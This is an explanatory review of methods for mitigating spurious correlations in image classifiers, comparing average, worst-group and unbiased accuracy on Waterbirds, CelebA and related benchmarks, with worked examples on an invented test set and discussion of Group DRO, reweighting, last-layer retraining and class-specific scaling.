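# Evaluating methods against spurious correlations: average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and counterfactual measures of reliance

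## Spurious correlations, groups and the methods being compared

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between some property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but should not decide the prediction. The usual setting is classification, in which a program called a classifier learns from examples labelled by people how to label new ones. The classifier can learn to rely on whatever accompanies a label in those examples instead of on the labelled thing itself. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, so a classifier can label many pictures of cows correctly by detecting grass. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a more worrying case, in which networks for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals.

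A spurious attribute is a property of the input that is correlated with the label in the training data but that the analyst judges should not decide the prediction. A core feature is a property that should decide it, such as the shape of the animal. The analyst has to judge because the training data do not determine which correlations a classifier may use. Cows really are often found on grass, for example, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) wonder in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* whether removing such cues is a good strategy overall, since context can be useful.

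Researchers have proposed many mitigation methods, which train or adjust a classifier so that a spurious correlation does less harm. They usually compare these methods by accuracy on all test examples and by accuracy on the group of examples that the classifier classifies least accurately. The two measures can rank the same methods differently.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Many of these comparisons use Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They took bird photographs from an existing collection, cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a new scene: ocean or lake for a water background, bamboo or broadleaf forest for a land background. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land,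 and gave the remaining 5% of each the other background. The result is 4,795 training images, with 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and just 56 waterbirds on land. (Anyone who looks these counts up should know that Kirichenko and colleagues print them with birds and backgrounds exchanged, so that waterbirds on water appear as the largest group. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, have the same slip.)

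CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The classifier must decide whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is the annotated gender (male or female). In the training set, about 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so 1,387 of its 162,770 images show blond men.

### How ordinary training comes to use the background

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It adjusts the classifier to minimise the average loss over all training examples, where the loss measures how badly the classifier does on one example. ERM does not treat backgrounds specially, but a classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly, so it could achieve most of the available reduction in loss while ignoring the birds.

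A rule based on the bird would classify those 4,555 correctly, and the other 240 as well. ERM does not learn this rule, partly because some features are easier to learn than others. Ye and colleagues describe ERM as favouring the spurious attribute whenever it is both strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the core feature. Idrissi and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear classifier on synthetic data with one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 columns of noise. A classifier using only the core feature would misclassify about one case in a hundred billion, but the spurious feature has four times the scale, so training picks it up much faster. ERM used the spurious feature to separate most of each class and the noise columns to memorise the exceptions.

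Memorisation is also part of why networks rely on the background. A modern network is large enough to fit every training image, including the mismatched ones. Once it has memorised those exceptions individually, little training loss remains to make it learn to use the bird. With standard settings, the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues correctly labelled 100% of the Waterbirds training images in every group, but only 60% of the test images in the worst group.

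In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) turned this into a more precise hypothesis, suggesting that very large models tend towards solutions that require memorising few examples. Because core features are also noisy, a classifier that used them would still have to memorise some examples, and one that used the background might have to memorise fewer. In simulations with 3,000 data points, large models did worse than small ones on the worst group only if the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core one. Making the groups equal in size removed this effect, as did replacing the spurious feature with noise. These results are for models trained with extra weight on the minority groups. Under plain ERM, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

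A network that relies on a spurious correlation may still learn the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on two-part images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder picture below, where the top half matched the label in every training example. On test images whose halves disagreed, accuracy in the worst group was 0%. They then fitted a logistic regression to the features that the network computes just before its final decision, using data without the correlation. This recovered the lower half with high accuracy for two of the three kinds of harder picture, so in those cases the network had the information but its last layer made little use of it.

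### Groups and the accuracies computed from them

A group is the set of all examples that share a label $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious attribute, written $g = (y, a)$. Two types of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Minority groups, such as waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, are rare in training because they break the usual pairing of label and attribute.

Write $f(x)$ for the predicted label of input $x$, $n_g$ for the number of test examples in group $g$, $n$ for the number in all, and $G$ for the set of groups. The accuracy on one group is the share of its examples that the classifier gets right:

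$$\mathrm{acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The summary figures are different ways of combining these group accuracies.

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g \in G} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\mathrm{acc}_g$$

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g \in G}\, \mathrm{acc}_g$$

$$\text{unbiased accuracy} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \mathrm{acc}_g$$

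Average accuracy weights each group by its size, whereas unbiased accuracy, the plain mean over groups, gives 56 images as much say as 3,498. (Ye and colleagues define the last two in the same way, but their printed formulas have "≠" where "=" belongs, and so count mistakes.)

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues gave the error (one minus accuracy) of an ERM classifier on each Waterbirds group in their ICLR 2020 slides, which have the same title as the paper. The table shows those errors beside each group's share of the training set.

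| Group | Training images | Share of training set | ERM error | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0.21 | 0.008 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0.40 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to 0.027, which the slides round to 0.03, so the classifier's average accuracy is about 97%. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%. The unweighted mean of the four errors is 0.166, which gives an unbiased accuracy of about 83%.

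The weights in that average come from the training set. For the test set, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background, because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images to measure. They then weighted the four test accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set, so "average accuracy" on Waterbirds means accuracy when the background matches the bird 95% of the time. Counting mistakes on the test images without this weighting would have given an error of about 0.13 instead of 0.03, assuming landbirds are as common in the test set as in training.

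All of these figures come from counting right and wrong answers on a fixed set of images. One can also test a classifier by changing the background behind a bird and checking whether the prediction changes.

### The objectives of ERM and Group DRO

The best-known mitigation method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), changes the training objective. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss of a classifier with parameters $\theta$ on the training examples in group $g$, let $m_g$ be the number of those examples, and let $m$ be the size of the training set.

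| ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|
| $\min_{\theta} \sum_{g} \frac{m_g}{m}\, L_g(\theta)$ | $\min_{\theta} \max_{g}\, L_g(\theta)$ |

ERM is the training counterpart of average accuracy, and Group DRO is the training counterpart of worst-group accuracy. The 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight under ERM, but all of it under Group DRO for as long as their group has the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues shifts the weight more gradually. It keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scales each update to the classifier by the weight of the example's group.

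Memorisation can remove the difference between ERM and Group DRO. If a network fits every training example perfectly, the loss is zero in every group, and the network is optimal under both objectives. On CelebA with standard settings, the two methods reached the same worst-group test accuracy, 41.1%. Group DRO started to help only after Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for instance with a strong penalty on large parameter values. With that penalty, Group DRO rose to 86.7%, while ERM fell slightly, to 37.8%. Group DRO's gain depended on both the objective and the penalty, so a comparison that names only the objective leaves out part of the method.

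### Other mitigation methods

Reweighting gives each training example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so that all groups have equal total weight in training. Resampling balances the groups by either drawing from each equally often or discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest.

Discarding leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, yet it works surprisingly well. Across four benchmarks, Idrissi and colleagues found that its mean worst-group accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for Group DRO and 73.5% for ERM. Unlike Group DRO, reweighting keeps its weights fixed from the start. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses (those where every local minimum is also a global one), some fixed set of weights always leads to the Group DRO solution. For neural networks, such a set may not exist.

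Just Train Twice (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) first trains an ERM classifier for a limited time and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second classifier on data in which those examples appear many times. The hope is that the mistakes come largely from the minority groups. This was partly true on Waterbirds, where the mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the mistakes collected.

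Kirichenko and colleagues based deep feature reweighting (DFR) on their finding about hidden features. DFR retrains only the last layer of an ERM network, using a small held-out set in which all groups are equally common.

### Which methods need group labels, and when

Labelling every training image with its background, or every face with a gender, costs money, so papers emphasize whether a method needs group labels. That depends on the stage, and no method in the table needs the labels to make a prediction on a new image.

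| Method | Group labels on the training set | Group labels on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | To choose settings by worst-group accuracy |
| Reweighting or resampling groups | Yes | To choose settings by worst-group accuracy |
| Group DRO | Yes | To choose settings by worst-group accuracy |
| Just Train Twice | No | To choose settings, including when to stop the first classifier |
| DFR | No | To assemble the balanced set for the last layer |

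The right-hand column matters because choosing a method's settings, such as the learning rate or when to stop training, can also require group labels. Researchers try many combinations of settings and keep whichever does best on a validation set, labelled examples held back from training. If they judge by worst-group accuracy, those examples need group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Idrissi and colleagues ran the same check on seven methods and found mean losses of between 10 and 24 points. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing among classifiers than for training them.

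Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy for a classifier they selected by that same measure, so the figure depends on how thoroughly they searched for good settings. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for ERM on Waterbirds in their main comparison, while Idrissi and colleagues, who tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, report 85.5%. Both teams started from the same type of network and selected by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The difference of nearly 22 points is larger than many of the gains that papers report for new methods, so figures from different papers are a poor basis for ranking methods.

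### An invented test set

The worked examples below use an invented test set of 1,000 images, 500 of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, in which the background matches the bird in 95% of each class. Waterbirds itself would complicate the examples. Its landbirds outnumber its waterbirds by more than three to one, so a classifier can do badly on waterbirds because they are rare as well as because of the background. Calculating average accuracy also requires weights from a different set of images.

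| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 475 | 25 |
| Landbirds | 25 | 475 |

Here average accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by 1,000. It gives each matched group a weight of 0.475 and each minority group a weight of 0.025. Misclassifying one more waterbird on land lowers average accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, unbiased accuracy by 1 point, and that group's accuracy by 4 points.

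## Why average accuracy and worst-group accuracy disagree

### Two classifiers on the invented test set

The disagreement is easy to calculate for two hypothetical classifiers. Classifier A uses only the background, so it labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird. Classifier B uses only the bird and is right 85% of the time in every group.

| Accuracy | Waterbirds on water (475) | Waterbirds on land (25) | Landbirds on water (25) | Landbirds on land (475) | Average | Worst group |
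|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| B (bird only) | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A's average accuracy is 10 points higher than B's, but its worst-group accuracy is 85 points lower. Of the 1,000 images, A misclassifies only the 50 that show a bird on an unusual background, while B misclassifies about 150, spread evenly across the images.

One might hope that a third classifier could combine the two cues and do well on both measures. With these numbers it can't. Take an image in which the background is water but the bird looks to B like a landbird. Among images with water backgrounds, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by 475 to 25, or 19 to 1. B's verdict points the other way, but only at odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. If the two cues err independently (B is no more likely to misjudge a bird on the wrong background than on the right one), the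 odds multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird} \mid \text{both cues})}{P(\text{landbird} \mid \text{both cues})} = \frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.15}{0.85} \approx 3.4$$

So the bird is still more than three times as likely to be a waterbird, and the rule with the best average accuracy is A, which follows the background whenever the cues conflict. In expected counts, the cues conflict on 185 of the 1,000 images, and the background gives the correct label on 142.5 of those and the bird on 42.5. Following the bird instead would give 100 fewer correct answers, which is A's entire lead over B.

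Even a learner with unlimited data and no bias towards easy features would end up with A, because A is the best rule for the average. Ease of learning and memorisation are therefore not the only reasons ERM uses the background. Selecting a model by average accuracy has the same effect. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), tuning by ordinary validation accuracy produced classifiers that did consistently badly on minority groups. When the spurious attribute was simple, such as the brightness of the background or the opacity of a watermark, the classifiers used almost nothing else. Mean accuracy over the groups tended to be higher on versions of the data with a weaker correlation and only one minority group.

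### When the cues come in degrees

B's predictions are all equally reliable, which is unrealistic. A sharp photograph of a duck on a lawn gives stronger evidence about the bird than a blurred one. To maximize average accuracy, a classifier should predict against the background whenever the evidence from the bird exceeds 19 to 1.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a simple model of such graded cues. Each image has a background measurement $z_s$ and a bird measurement $z_c$. Both follow normal distributions with variance 1. The mean of $z_c$ is $+\mu_c$ for one type of bird and $-\mu_c$ for the other, and the mean of $z_s$ is $+\mu_s$ or $-\mu_s$ depending on the background. A linear classifier adds the measurements with weights $w_s$ and $w_c$ and predicts from the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

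$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_c\mu_c + w_s\mu_s}{\sqrt{w_c^2+w_s^2}}\right) \text{ on matched images,} \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_c\mu_c - w_s\mu_s}{\sqrt{w_c^2+w_s^2}}\right) \text{ on mismatched ones,}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The best weights for matched images are $(\mu_s, \mu_c)$. For mismatched images they are $(-\mu_s, \mu_c)$, so the best classifier there counts a water background as evidence for a landbird.

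Suppose $\mu_c$ is 1.04, so that the bird measurement alone gives 85% accuracy, and $\mu_s$ is 2. The best classifier for matched images then gets about 99% of them right but only 10% of the mismatched ones, which averages 94% on a 95-to-5 mix. Any weight on the background, positive or negative, raises accuracy on one kind of image and lowers it on the other, so the linear classifier with the best worst-group accuracy gives the background no weight and gets 85% on both kinds of image. These figures are close to those for A and B, although a classifier in this model can weight the two cues in any proportion.

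The conflict depends on the bird being harder to recognise than the background is to exploit. If B were right 96% of the time instead of 85%, it would beat A on both measures. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) gives a related decomposition for a model with normally distributed features. It splits worst-group error into two competing terms, which measure how far the classifier follows the spurious direction and how far it follows the core direction. A method that only suppresses the spurious term usually lowers average accuracy, at least while the test data keep the training correlation, but one that strengthens the core term can improve worst-group accuracy without that loss.

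### One mix of groups or every mix

A's 95% average accuracy depends entirely on the make-up of the test set. If $p$ is the share of images in which the background matches the bird, A's average accuracy is exactly $p$. B's is 85% for any $p$, so the two tie when $p$ is 85%. When $p$ is 70%, B leads by 15 points, and when $p$ is 50%, A does no better than chance. As long as all four groups are present, worst-group accuracy stays at 0% for A and 85% for B.

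More generally, give each group $g$ a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1. Average accuracy on that mix is $\sum_g q_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g$. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest term, and it equals that term when all the weight falls on that group:

$$\min_{q} \sum_{g} q_g\, \mathrm{acc}_g = \min_{g}\, \mathrm{acc}_g$$

Worst-group accuracy is the average accuracy on the least favourable mix of groups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states the same equivalence for losses, namely that minimising the loss on the worst mix of groups is the same problem as minimising the loss on the worst group. Average accuracy describes performance on one mix, whereas worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for every mix, including a test set made up entirely of waterbirds on land.

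Many intermediate positions are possible. A is the better choice for someone confident that at least 90% of backgrounds will match, because its average then can't fall below 90%. If the share might drop to 80%, B is the safer choice. *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes* applies this idea to training. Its method protects against mixes within a limited distance of a reference mix and learns how large that distance should be. It also allows for changes inside each group, which neither average nor worst-group accuracy takes into account. For example, both figures could change if the waterbirds on land in next year's photographs are a different species.

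The dependence on the mix also explains why mitigation methods often have lower average accuracy than ERM. Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, attribute the drop to a mismatch between the training objective and the test data. They weight each training example by the ratio of its group's frequency in the test data to its frequency in the training data. Suppose 95% of backgrounds match the bird in training but only half will match in use. Each matched example then gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each mismatched one gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. With those weights, the background carries no information about the bird, and B becomes the better rule on average too.

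However, Shen and Zhao show that calculating the weights requires knowing the test distribution. Their method assumes that every value of the spurious attribute is equally common within each class at test time, and they report leading results on both average and worst-group accuracy. But if 95% of backgrounds still match the class where the classifier is used, it has been trained for the wrong distribution.

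Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found much the same thing by studying the methods themselves in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining a network's last layer on held-out data can raise worst-group accuracy even when the groups in those data are imbalanced, which had puzzled researchers. In their experiments, retraining brought no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out set was better balanced. The experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the geometry of the network's features explained the gain. In at least this family of methods, the gain comes mainly from fitting the last layer to a different mix of groups.

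### Which accuracy to aim for

The case for average accuracy is strongest when the mix of groups is known and stable. Someone sorting a large archive of photographs from the same sites as the training images would need a good reason to choose B, which would make three times as many mistakes as A. Average accuracy also uses every test image. The worst group in the invented set contains only 25, so a measured accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 7 points, and if three images were mislabelled, even a perfect classifier would score only 88%. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds itself contains incorrect labels.

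But analysts rarely know the mix of groups as well as they think. A correlation often comes from how someone collected the data, as with the hospital-specific tokens in chest X-rays, and one new hospital is enough to break it. The total number of mistakes also doesn't show whom they affect. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) aims to improve worst-group accuracy because good average performance masks poor performance on minorities. Hill and colleagues point to medicine and criminal justice, where the groups may differ by race, gender or age. Yang and colleagues observe that when the groups are demographic, maximising worst-group performance is the same as minimax fairness, a standard from the algorithmic fairness literature under which better results for one group can't make up for worse results for another.

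The objection to worst-group accuracy is that it ignores accuracy in every group but the worst. A classifier that is right 84% of the time in one group and 99% in the other three ranks below B, although few people would prefer B. Preparing for every mix of groups also means giving up accuracy to guard against mixes that will never occur. A's users, for example, may never see a collection of mostly waterbirds on land.

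Worst-group accuracy seems the better target for a product that will go to unknown hospitals, or wherever good results for other groups don't make up for the wrong done by mistakes in one group. It doesn't seem better for the photo archive. Papers could make the choice easier by reporting accuracy on every group. Readers could then calculate the average for whatever mix of groups they expect and find the break-even point between two methods, as above. When there are more than two groups, the worst-group and average accuracy aren't enough to do this.

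### Changing the balance after training

If methods differ partly in where they settle between the two measures, some of their apparent gains may have nothing to do with better training. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, tested this by adjusting classifiers that had already finished training. A classifier gives each class $c$ a score $p_c(x)$ and predicts the class with the highest one. Seo and Han multiply each score by a constant first:

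$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\; s_c\, p_c(x)$$

With two classes whose scores add up to 1, only the ratio of the constants matters. If the constant for "blond" is $r$ times the one for "not blond", the classifier predicts "blond" whenever the blond score exceeds $1/(1+r)$. A ratio of 1 gives the usual threshold of 0.5, and a ratio of 9 lowers it to 0.1.

On CelebA, ERM does worst on blond men, whom it tends to classify as not blond. Lowering the threshold for predicting blond corrects many of these errors, but the classifier then also labels more dark-haired people blond. People who are not blond make up about 85% of the dataset, so average accuracy falls. Each ratio gives one pair of average and worst-group accuracies, and the pairs trace a trade-off curve for a single trained network.

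Using a ResNet-18 (a fairly small image network), Seo and Han report a worst-group accuracy of 34.5% for ERM, 82.8% for ERM after scaling and 88.4% for Group DRO. Scaling recovered about 48 of the 54 points between ERM and Group DRO without retraining.

The 82.8% needs careful reading. In their main comparison, Seo and Han chose the constants separately for each measure, so the scaled classifier's worst-group accuracy comes from one set of constants and the average accuracy printed beside it from another. No single classifier has both. Their appendix gives accuracies that do belong together:

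| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 95.5% |
| ERM, scaled for a high average | 45.0% | 95.8% |
| ERM, scaled for a high worst group | 82.1% | 92.2% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 93.2% |

On CelebA, Group DRO beats the scaled classifier in the row above it on both measures, so its result lies beyond ERM's curve. An earlier version of the paper, *Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2023), made the stronger claim that the gains of existing methods "mainly come from trade-offs at the expense of average accuracy" and that a scaled ERM baseline matches or even outperforms recent methods. The later version says only that gains often involve a loss of average accuracy. The weaker claim fits these figures better, because scaling can achieve most of Group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy but not the last 6 points.

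Scaling can't help every classifier. Classifier A gives identical scores to all images with a land background, so no constants can separate the waterbirds among them from the landbirds. At most, scaling can make A label every image a waterbird or every image a landbird, and its worst-group accuracy stays at 0%. Scaling works on CelebA because ERM's scores there already carry information about hair colour. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found core features in networks that hardly used them. Scaling only moves the boundary between classes and leaves the network unchanged, which matters when measuring reliance.

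### Robust coverage

Comparing methods at a single setting rewards whichever method happened to settle at the more flattering point. Seo and Han therefore propose a summary of the whole curve, robust coverage. For each level $c$ of average accuracy, one finds the highest worst-group accuracy that scaling can reach while keeping the average at $c$ or above. Robust coverage is the area under the resulting curve:

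$$\text{robust coverage} = \int_0^1 \max_{s\,:\,\mathrm{avg}(s)\,\ge\, c} \mathrm{wga}(s)\; dc$$

where $s$ stands for the constants, $\mathrm{avg}(s)$ and $\mathrm{wga}(s)$ are the average and worst-group accuracy they give, and levels that no constants reach count as zero. B reaches a worst-group accuracy of 0.85 for every level up to 0.85 and nothing beyond, so its coverage is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. A's coverage is zero.

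The advantage is that a method can't score well just by moving along a curve that ERM could also follow, and has to push the curve outwards instead. Seo and Han also develop a version of scaling that adapts the constants to each image, which can reach combinations of accuracies that one fixed set of constants can't.

Robust coverage is a coarse measure of the trade-off, though, because most of the area under the curve comes from levels of average accuracy that are easy to reach. For scaled ERM on CelebA, the range from 0 to 92.2% contributes roughly 0.76, while the range from 92.2% to 95.8%, where the two accuracies trade off, contributes at most 0.03. The score therefore mostly reflects the highest worst-group accuracy on the curve. Two methods whose curves cross can also have the same coverage but suit different users. Anyone deploying a classifier still has to choose one set of constants,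 and choosing them for worst-group accuracy requires group labels on held-out images.

### Precision and other measures

Other measures besides average accuracy can fall as worst-group accuracy rises. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and compared worst-group accuracy with several other measures. Unbiased accuracy, which they call adjusted accuracy, rose roughly linearly with worst-group accuracy, while worst-case precision fell roughly linearly. They report that many other measures show the same inverse relation.

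Precision is the share of a classifier's predictions of a class that are correct. It can fall while accuracy on the blond groups rises. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 people are blond. With a high threshold, a classifier correctly labels 120 of them blond and wrongly labels 17 others blond, so its precision for "blond" is 88% and its average accuracy is 95%. With a lower threshold, it correctly labels 138 but wrongly includes 68 others. It now misses 12 blond people instead of 30, and presumably finds more of the blond men, but its precision drops to 67% and its average accuracy to 92%.

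In a medical setting those 68 people would be healthy patients with a positive result. Yang and colleagues call low precision at high worst-group accuracy alarming for applications such as diagnosis. If a hospital adopts a method because of its worst-group accuracy, doctors there may learn to distrust its positive results.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much worst-group accuracy is lost by stopping training when overall accuracy is highest instead of when worst-group accuracy is highest. The mean loss over six datasets was 15.0 points, close to the range that Idrissi and colleagues found. The loss was between 13.7 and 30.9 points on the four datasets that Yang and colleagues list as having imbalanced classes (CelebA, two medical datasets and one of online comments), but only 5.1 and 1.9 points on the other two. Much of the disagreement in this comparison may therefore come from rare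 classes and not from spurious attributes as such.

That affects how widely one of their more encouraging results applies. Stopping training at the best worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, lost only 1.8 points on average. This should work when the worst group belongs to a class with low accuracy overall, as blond men do. On the invented test set it would fail by selecting A, which is right on 95% of both waterbirds and landbirds, against 85% for B.

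### When both accuracies rise

Some papers report gains on both measures, which makes their definition of "average" worth checking. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares ERM with Learning from Failure, a method that needs no group labels, on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rises from 64.9% with ERM to 79.1% with Learning from Failure, and average accuracy from 90.7% to 91.9%.

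The same comparison includes a version of Waterbirds in which every training image has the matching background, and ERM's average accuracy there is 74.8%. If that average were weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, it would exclude the mismatched images, and ERM would almost certainly score far higher. So these averages must give the minority groups much more weight than they have in training. With such weights, improving accuracy on the minority groups raises the average directly, so the two measures are less likely to disagree. The straight-line relation that Yang and colleagues found between worst-group and adjusted accuracy is unsurprising for the same reason, since adjusted accuracy gives every group equal weight, including the worst.

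The choice of ERM's settings also affects the comparison. In their benchmark, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) weight average accuracy by training shares and find that every mitigation method beats ERM on both measures on CelebA. But they chose all settings, including ERM's, by worst-group accuracy, and their ERM classifier has an average accuracy of only 83.4%, compared with 95.5% for Seo and Han's. Part of the apparent gain in average accuracy is probably due to tuning ERM for the worst group, which lowered its average.

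### More groups and more classes

Joshi and colleagues compared ERM with eight mitigation methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and three datasets with more groups: UrbanCars, SpuCoAnimals (birds and dogs) and SpuCoSun (scenes, each with a generated object added). They treat PDE, which uses group labels in training, as the best method overall.

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | ERM, worst group | ERM, average | PDE, worst group | PDE, average | PDE, gap |
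|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 80.1% | 97.8% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 2.1 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 78.7% | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 1.0 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 56.8% | 96.4% | 84.3% | 92.2% | 7.9 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 39.0% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 78.7% | 8.6 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 29.3% | 96.0% | 67.6% | 77.7% | 10.1 |

The gap between PDE's two accuracies widens from 1 or 2 points with four groups to about 10 with 16. (Their text also puts the gap averaged over methods at no more than 5 points on the four-group datasets. The figures in their own table average about 7 on Waterbirds, even without ERM.)

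Joshi and colleagues attribute the widening mainly to the difficulty of finding settings that work for many poorly served groups at once. With 16 groups, Group DRO gave very different weights to minority groups of the same size within one class. They think this leads it to overfit to one of them.

Some of the widening would occur even if every group were equally hard, because the lowest of 16 noisy measurements tends to be lower than the lowest of four. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group. If a classifier's true accuracy were 75% in all 16 groups, its worst measured accuracy would still be about 5 points below that by chance, compared with 3 points for four groups of the same size.

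The number of classes seems to matter separately from the number of groups. UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals both have eight groups, but UrbanCars has two classes and SpuCoAnimals has four. Across methods, the correlation between worst-group and average accuracy is near zero on UrbanCars and strongly negative on SpuCoAnimals. Joshi and colleagues say that a controlled experiment is impossible because changing the number of classes or groups changes other things about the data. The networks for the two SpuCo datasets also had different pretraining from the rest. The trend is based on five datasets and could have other causes.

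On SpuCoSun, ranking methods by one measure can hide large differences on the other. ERM has the highest average accuracy, 96.0%, but the lowest worst-group accuracy. Resampling to balance the groups has the highest worst-group accuracy, 69.9%, but averages 79.1%. SSA, which infers the training groups from labelled validation data, reaches 68.7% on the worst group and 83.9% on average. Ranking by worst-group accuracy alone puts resampling ahead of SSA by 1.2 points, about the size of the variation between training runs, even though SSA's average accuracy is nearly 5 points higher.

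## What worst-group accuracy shows about reliance, and what it misses

Researchers use worst-group accuracy both to rank methods and as evidence of whether a classifier uses the spurious attribute. Ye and colleagues state that a model's worst-group accuracy will be high if the model does not exploit spurious attributes. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) call worst-group accuracy the standard metric for evaluating whether models use spurious correlations, and take a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong sign that they do.

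Reliance is how much a classifier's output changes when only the spurious attribute changes, for example when the same duck is shown on a lawn instead of a lake. Worst-group accuracy is measured on different ducks in each setting, so it can be low even if the classifier doesn't rely on the background, or high even if it does. Two more hypothetical classifiers on the invented test set illustrate both cases.

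### Low worst-group accuracy without reliance

Like B, classifier C uses only the bird. But suppose the 25 photographs of waterbirds on land were taken from far away at dusk, and C gets only 15 of them right. Its accuracy is 60% in that group and 85% in the other three, which gives an average of about 84.4%. The table compares C with A, B and a classifier D, described below.

| Classifier | Waterbirds on water (475) | Waterbirds on land (25) | Landbirds on water (25) | Landbirds on land (475) | Average | Worst group | Answers that change with the background |
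|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| B (bird only) | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0% |
| C (bird only, poor photographs in one group) | 85% | 60% | 85% | 85% | 84.4% | 60% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% |

C's worst-group accuracy is 24 points below its average, a gap that Le and colleagues would count as a strong sign of reliance. But changing the birds' backgrounds wouldn't change any of C's answers, because a blurred bird stays just as blurred on a new background. A classifier that labels every image a waterbird is an even simpler counterexample. It can't be relying on the background, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%, the same as A's.

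Ignoring the background does have a weaker consequence. Let $z$ stand for everything the classifier uses about the bird. Suppose that within each class $y$, $z$ has the same distribution on both backgrounds $a$:

$$P(z \mid y, a) = P(z \mid y)$$

If $z$ has the same distribution in both groups of a class, a classifier that uses only $z$ must be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land then shows reliance on the background, apart from sampling error. A dataset made by pasting birds onto scenes can satisfy this condition if its makers choose the scenes at random within each class. Photographs of real people are unlikely to satisfy it, because blond men and blond women may differ in hair length, styling and lighting as well as in gender, and any of these could make hair color harder to classify in one group.

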